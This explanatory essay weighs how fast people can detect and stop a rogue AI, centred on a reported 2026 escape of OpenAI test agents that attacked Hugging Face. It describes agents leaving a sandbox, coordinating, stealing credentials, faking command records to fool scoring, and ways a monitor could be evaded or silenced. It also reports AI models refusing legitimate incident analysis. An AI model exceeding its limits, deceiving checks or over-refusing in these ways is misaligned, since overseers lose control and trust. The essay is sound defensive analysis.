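
Whether people can stop a rogue AI in time depends on how long the harmful steps take and how soon someone notices them. A ship's crew usually notices a missile soon after it clears the radar horizon. In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and the AI's developer took another week to learn that its models were responsible.

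### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools by itself) has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full abilities. Hundreds of agents escaped the sandbox and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

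Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that many of the tasks were impossible and that agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face instead believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions, according to a passage Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

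On either account, the agents pursued an aim that nobody had authorized, which meets one half of the definition of a rogue AI. The other half is resisting attempts to stop it, and the evidence for that is mixed. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the attacker as rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed one path. But Wijk and colleagues report that when Hugging Face revoked the last credentials, one agent mistook the failure for an overloaded service and decided to wait. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast such an attack can move than of how hard it would be to stop a determined AI.

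The times in the following table are in UTC and come mostly from a technical report by OpenAI.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7, about 21:00 | The first agents in the investigators' records start work |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal passwords and keys |
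| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 12, early morning | Agents have administrator access to several clusters of servers |
| July 13, 14:14 | Hugging Face's last recorded action by the agents |

The agents took just over three days to get from the internet to the first secrets, and another eleven and a half hours to run their first command. According to OpenAI, they then went from one server to control of several clusters in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says they gained that control earlier, at 22:43 on July 11, six and a half hours after the first command. An old configuration error let them do it with a stolen credential.

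Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, 7,677 of them on July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds that day. A person who spent ten seconds reading each of that day's actions would have needed 21 hours. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), but the agents could replace a failed attempt almost immediately.

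They could also recruit help quickly. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared service that supplied software packages, and some 700 joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been exchanging messages this way for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined, most of them soon after it began.

At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Activity on the message board had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, so the attack might have gone further if the coordinators had kept running.

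### How long it took people to notice

July 11 was a Saturday, and about 46 hours passed between the first command and the last recorded action on Monday. Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings, but according to noze, nothing connected them or raised their priority. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI software that sorts alerts uncovered the attack. The company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Hugging Face describes such attacks as running "at machine speed", but it evidently still expects a person to be useful if the alarm comes early enough.

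Analyzing the attack caused further delay because Anthropic's models refused much of the work. Their safeguards treated the investigators' study of the attack code like an attack. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and then completed in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

OpenAI had much earlier warnings. Agents in a training run first reached the internet through the package service on May 26. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

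On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the package service. OpenAI investigated the next day and found that agents had taken control of the service. It rebuilt the service and fixed the flaw that had let them in. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet about three hours after the first agents in the investigators' records started work.

OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 55 days after they first gained access to the internet and a week after the intrusion ended. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials while investigating another attack by its agents, one on its own systems, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them. Until July 20, Hugging Face did not know who was behind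 the intrusion, although OpenAI already knew that its agents had misbehaved.

The alarms worked reasonably well, but people did not recognize the evidence they had as a threat. The same happened at Tower 22, where the radar showed the approaching drone. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued the wrong aims) as of security.

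Other incidents in 2026 also involved long delays. One at Australia's Medicare portal happened in June and was discovered in August, but the Australian government only heard about it on September 10. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that incidents in its own tests went back to April. The time between an incident and its disclosure is only an upper limit on how long it took to notice, because companies often investigate before they tell anyone.

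### Why some steps need an automatic answer

Many security specialists stress the speed of AI attackers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy are new but its techniques are not. If so, familiar defenses still apply, but some have to act before a person can.

The theft of Hugging Face's first secrets supports this view. An agent uploaded a specially made dataset at 04:35, and three minutes later the server returned the secrets. By 05:04 they were on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. Even with an immediate alarm, a responder would have had three minutes to prevent the theft and 29 to keep the secrets from spreading. After that, Hugging Face had to replace the secrets, because blocking the agent that stole them would have done little good.

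Copying data can be just as fast. The agents downloaded one private file of 731 megabytes, which takes about a minute over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A rogue AI might also try to copy itself by sending out its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If the weights fill one terabyte, the copy takes

8,000 gigabits / 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes over a fast connection. A limit of 100 megabits a second on outgoing traffic would stretch that to more than 22 hours. In point defense, nobody can slow down the missile, but a network's owner can build in such limits long before an attack.

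Attacks in which people direct an AI are also getting faster. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its model Claude did most of the work. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an intruder whose AI agent went from a vulnerable program to the theft of an internal database in four stages within an hour. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* dates the case to May 10, 2026. Both accounts of this case come from companies that sell security products, but the timing is consistent with what happened at Hugging Face.

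The UK AI Security Institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete its 32-step simulated attack, or about 38 minutes per step. The 13 hours at Hugging Face therefore seem less extraordinary, although the two attacks are too different to compare closely. The agents' advantage came largely from their numbers and from working through a weekend without rest.

Self-copying programs are much faster than either. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten seconds, one infection becomes more than 100,000 in under three minutes. The Slammer worm of 2003 spread this way and reached most vulnerable servers in about ten minutes. A worm repeats a single attack that its author prepared in advance, so one software fix can stop it. A rogue AI could write a worm and then adapt it, but it would need time to find a flaw that enough machines share. As with network floods, nobody could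 approve a response to each infected machine.

### Why a takeover might need months

A takeover requires much more than breaking into a company. The AI would have to gain lasting control of so many resources that people could no longer remove it. It would need computers to run on, money, and access to systems that its developer can't simply switch off. Much of that depends on banks, suppliers and employees, who work more slowly than software.

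Suppose a rogue AI wants to rent 10,000 specialized chips at $2 an hour each, which costs $14.4 million a month. If it raises $1 million in the first month and doubles that amount every month, it needs almost four more months before it can pay the bill. On this view, people will have plenty of time to react if they notice the attack, so detection matters much more than the speed of the response.

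The advantage of a slow attack for the defender is easy to express. If people have a chance *p* of recognizing the attack in any given week, then

chance of staying unnoticed for *n* weeks = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an AI has a 10 percent chance of being detected each week, it has a 19 percent chance of going unnoticed for 16 weeks. Raising the weekly chance of detection to 30 percent cuts that to 0.3 percent. The same improvement helps far less against an attack that is over in a day, raising the chance of catching it in time only from 1.5 to 5 percent.

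These figures assume that the weeks are independent, which may not be true. An AI that finds a gap in the monitoring can use it every week, much as one design flaw can make every interceptor miss. At least 96 of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All were small, easily spotted tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring software, not people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the faked entries unless the monitors use other records.

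Even if a takeover needs months, people can respond only in the time left after they notice it. If they discover a four-month plan after three months, they have one month left, and the AI may already hold money and computers. On Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators called the July incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. A more capable AI could well be harder to notice than hundreds of agents posting messages in a shared service.

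The estimate of months also assumes the AI has to acquire its computers. An AI inside a large developer already runs on thousands of powerful machines, and by July 19 OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's research network. The developer can still shut those machines down as long as it controls them, so a rogue AI would need outside resources mainly to survive a shutdown.

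Practice can also make preparation much faster. OpenAI's agents first tried to reach the internet through the package service on May 8 and succeeded 18 days later. In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, they succeeded within a few hours. Many more agents were running by then, but the model behind most of the July attack had also trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. An estimate of preparation time that is safe for a first attempt may therefore be far too long for a second.

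### Which stages leave time for a person

Both views describe part of the same attack. A takeover could take months and still include steps that last minutes.

| Stage | Likely duration | Time for a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the limits of the sandbox | Weeks at first, hours with practice | Yes, if someone understands the warnings |
| Finding a way into another organization | Days | Yes for the developer; the target may see nothing unusual |
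| Stealing the first credentials | Minutes | No |
| Spreading through a network | One to 13 hours | Yes, if an alarm reaches a responder quickly |
| Copying data or a model | A minute to a day, depending on limits | Only if the connection is slow |
| Spreading as a worm | Minutes | No |
| Gathering money and computers | Probably months | Yes, if the AI doesn't stay hidden |

These durations are rough, since they come from a handful of cases and some illustrative calculations, but they are enough to show that not every response to a rogue AI has to be automatic. A Phalanx crew has to deal with each missile separately, but the agents in the July attack all ran on OpenAI's computers, where one decision to stop the tests could have halted hundreds of them.

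No person could have checked each individual action, because the agents took one every 11 seconds. OpenAI already offers customers an automatic check in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run, then blocks them or asks the user. When OpenAI later tried this check on some of the agents' records, the check flagged most of the dangerous actions. Those experiments were preliminary, and the agents had not been trying to evade such a reviewer.

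The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems is a good test of whether a person could have responded in time. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19. The agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and gained full control of a server at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

A responder who paused the tests within ten minutes would probably have cut the agents off two and a half hours before they read the secrets, but would have had to act knowing only that some accounts were making unusual requests. The stolen secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool. If the agents had used them to silence it, people might not have received another alert, even if the rest of a takeover had taken months.

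## What an automatic response to a rogue AI would hit, and what a false alarm would cost

Harmless software also often makes unusual requests like those that triggered OpenAI's alert on July 19. A defender can recognize a missile by its flight toward a target, but a rogue AI could use an employee's account, rent servers like any other customer or persuade a person to act for it, all of which can look like ordinary business. The defender has to judge what an action would do and whether anyone authorized it.

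### What a monitor can tell apart

Some companies already automate this judgment. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for most individual and team customers of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second model reviews each risky command before it runs. A quick screening flags anything suspicious, and a slower review then clears most of the false alarms. The reviewing model sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving a command.

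| Anthropic's test | Quick screening alone | With the slower review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly flagged, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorized actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Like stricter settings on an air defense, the slower review produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

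Later results look better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with simulated attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In another study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. They stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while the check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, only about 5 percent stopped it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than owners, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product. But the lower rate among testers who had answered many requests fits what Hawley found about people who monitor automated systems.

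As in air defense, most alarms would be false. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A check that wrongly flags 0.4 percent of harmless actions and misses 17 percent of dangerous ones would raise about 4,000 false alarms and eight real ones each day.

These tests also don't show that the check can recognize a rogue AI. Anthropic tuned it to catch agents that are overeager or make honest mistakes. It detects dangerous commands, much as Phalanx detects a dangerous course without identifying the aircraft's owner. That is enough to block a command, because an agent shouldn't delete a company's backups whether it is hostile or confused.

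A hostile agent could try again after a refusal. Claude Code turns to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there, after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If each of three attempts had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, at least one would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43 percent

On the same assumption, an attack that needed five dangerous commands would get all five through without a refusal only about once in 7,000 tries. So the check is much better at revealing a long attack than at preventing one harmful act. But an agent that finds a working disguise can reuse it for every command.

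### Why large responses depend on who is attacking

Governments would need to know much more than whether a command is dangerous. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organization, ran in 2025, with participants playing the officials who advise the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The scenario then moved forward a week, and participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

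The participants found that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. An automatic response built for one case could do great harm in the other.

The participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, and these are better candidates for pre-delegation. One was to isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised. But the participants judged the government's ability to shut systems down to be poor, and they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first.

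The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what would work. Each lasted two hours, and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials. Participants also received the correct attribution a week into the scenario, which a real investigation might not manage. OpenAI took at least a week to identify its own agents, even though it had their records.

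### From one process to a whole network

The possible responses differ enormously in size. The times in this table are rough estimates and assume that the defender has prepared.

| Response | Time to take effect | Reach | Can people undo it? | Damage if mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a process | Seconds | One agent or job | Yes, by restarting it | Work since the last saved copy |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to minutes | Every person and program that uses them | Yes, within minutes to days | Services fail; administrators may lose access |
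| Disconnect a data center | Minutes | All its customers | Usually within hours | Outages at banks, hospitals and other customers |
| Shut down national or global networks | Hours to a day or more | Nearly everyone | Slowly | Payments, deliveries and emergency services fail |
| Destroy equipment | Minutes to hours | A building, or a region with a nuclear weapon | No | Deaths, long outages, possibly war |

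Even stopping processes can do a lot of damage at scale. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of programs on the company's computers, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A check blocked the attempt, but an automatic defense that stopped the same processes because of a false alarm would have ended the same jobs.

Disconnecting a data center from the network stops an AI inside from reaching other computers, but the AI can keep running and damaging whatever is in the building. Cutting the power shuts the AI down but also erases the computers' working memory, which investigators may need.

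In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor, for accidents in which AI systems might trigger one another faster than people can follow. If an AI deliberately resists control, he wants officials to authorize increasingly severe steps and to keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

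The distinction makes sense, because a hostile AI could resume its attack as soon as a circuit breaker reset. But in the first minutes, people may not know which kind of incident they face. The July attack is hard to classify even in hindsight, because the evidence that the agents resisted being stopped is mixed. Gruetzemacher also describes a short period after an AI escapes when it has not yet spread and still depends on computers that people can identify, and waiting for authorization could use up that period.

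### What RAND found about the largest responses

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could attempt alone, at short notice, if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He doubts all three.

One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse produces voltages in wires and antennas. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, a one-centimeter antenna would pick up

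50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which can destroy small components. A building with metal siding and no windows would reduce that to 50 volts, and data centers may offer similar protection. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would probably take them for the start of a nuclear war. The pulses could also wreck the power grid that people would need for fighting the AI.

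Another option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. American organizations run most of the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other servers keep copies of the information, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. People would also have to coordinate their response, and eventually the reconnection, without the internet.

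The last option is to release software that hunts the rogue AI or competes with it for computers. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but such software doesn't exist yet. To succeed, it might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and people could lose control of it too.

He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, which he notes would probably be better when people know where the AI is running. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide, and it is a good reason to act before an AI spreads that far.

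### Where automatic use stops being worthwhile

An automatic response saves time but sometimes acts on a false alarm. It is worthwhile if

*F* × *C* < *A* × *P* × *S*

where *F* is the number of false alarms a year, *C* the cost of each, *A* the number of real attacks a year and *P* the chance that the system detects an attack and stops it. *S* is the extra damage prevented by acting at once, compared with a person who decides ten minutes later.

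All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a real attack comes once in ten years, that the system stops 80 percent of attacks, and that acting at once prevents $100 million in damage. The benefit is then

0.1 × 0.8 × $100 million = $8 million a year

| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost of 100 false alarms a year | False alarms that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
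| Stop one process | $1,000 | $100,000 | 8,000 a year |
| Revoke a team's credentials | $20,000 | $2 million | 400 a year |
| Disconnect a data center for an hour | $10 million | $1 billion | 0.8 a year |
| Shut down a country's networks for a day | $10 billion | $1 trillion | One in 1,250 years |
| Destroy a data center | $20 billion | $2 trillion | One in 2,500 years |

With 100 false alarms a year, it is worth automating the stopping of processes and the revoking of a team's credentials, but not the disconnection of a data center. The dollar amounts leave out deaths, which would count further against the largest responses.

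Blocking a single command costs even less. According to Anthropic, after a false alarm in Claude Code the agent usually just has to retry once. If a retry costs ten cents, the 4,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example would cost $400 a day, or $146,000 a year, far less than the benefit. Stopping a process each time would cost $4 million a day. A check that is accurate enough for blocking commands can therefore still raise far too many false alarms to be used for stopping processes.

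Someone who fears a takeover could object that $100 million is much too low. Suppose instead that an attack capable of $10 trillion in damage comes once in 1,000 years, and that acting at once would prevent all of it. The benefit rises to $8 billion a year, so even disconnecting a data center is worthwhile with 100 false alarms, but shutting down a country's networks still isn't. Ten minutes also seems unlikely to matter so much there, when the shutdown itself might take a day to work. Gruetzemacher likewise considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns because of false alarms, with a possible exception for a crisis in which people have lost the ability to respond.

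A defender can reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If each raises 100 false alarms a year at random times, two of them will fall within ten minutes of each other about

100 × 100 × 20 / 525,600 ≈ 0.4 times a year

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. If each detector catches 80 percent of attacks, both will catch 64 percent, and the limit for disconnecting a data center falls from 0.8 to about 0.6 false alarms a year. Automatic disconnection would just be worthwhile. But the detectors may fail together, for example after a faulty software update like CrowdStrike's in 2024.

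An attacker could also set off the alarms deliberately so that the defense itself causes the outage. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to leave a system disconnected if they fail, so that an AI can't stay online by sabotaging them. This is a sound precaution, but it means that every breakdown disconnects the system, just as a false alarm would. A data center whose circuit breaker failed twice a year would lose $20 million to prevent an average of $8 million in damage.

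### The advantages of owning the hardware

Optimists point out that an AI needs chips, electricity and network connections, all of which people own. People can install switches, limit outgoing traffic and practice shutdowns long before an attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* cites a RAND paper according to which it's possible to protect critical infrastructure even from a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that defenders don't need to outsmart such an AI if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. For example, a motor can't run without power, whatever software controls it.

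Preparation can also speed up the larger decisions. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that international organizations can activate crisis procedures without waiting for states to reach a consensus. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk (2025)*.

Owning the hardware helps only if the owner knows what is running on it. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what they are doing. A developer knows much more about its own computers, so the optimists' case is strongest for small automatic responses inside one company. The company can choose the limits, test them on ordinary work and restart whatever it stops by mistake.

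### What if the AI has copies elsewhere

The main objection to small responses is that stopping a process does nothing about a copy on someone else's computer. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that divides its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that governments are relaxing their restrictions, then reassembles the AI.

Stored weights do no harm until something runs them, and a model split across scattered devices runs slowly. Suppose 1,000 home devices each hold one gigabyte of a one-terabyte model. If data must pass through every device in turn to produce each word, and each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, the model needs 50 seconds per word. A copy on rented servers would be much faster, but it would need money and an account that the provider can close.

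Small responses are also most useful before any copies exist. Sending out a terabyte of model weights takes at least several minutes, so if the process is stopped in the first minute, only a fragment gets out. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, which would make such copying harder.

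This answer depends on noticing the AI early. An AI that had weeks to copy itself could be running on several providers' computers, and investigators would have to find every copy. They would have to do this even if the internet were shut down. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from each computer.
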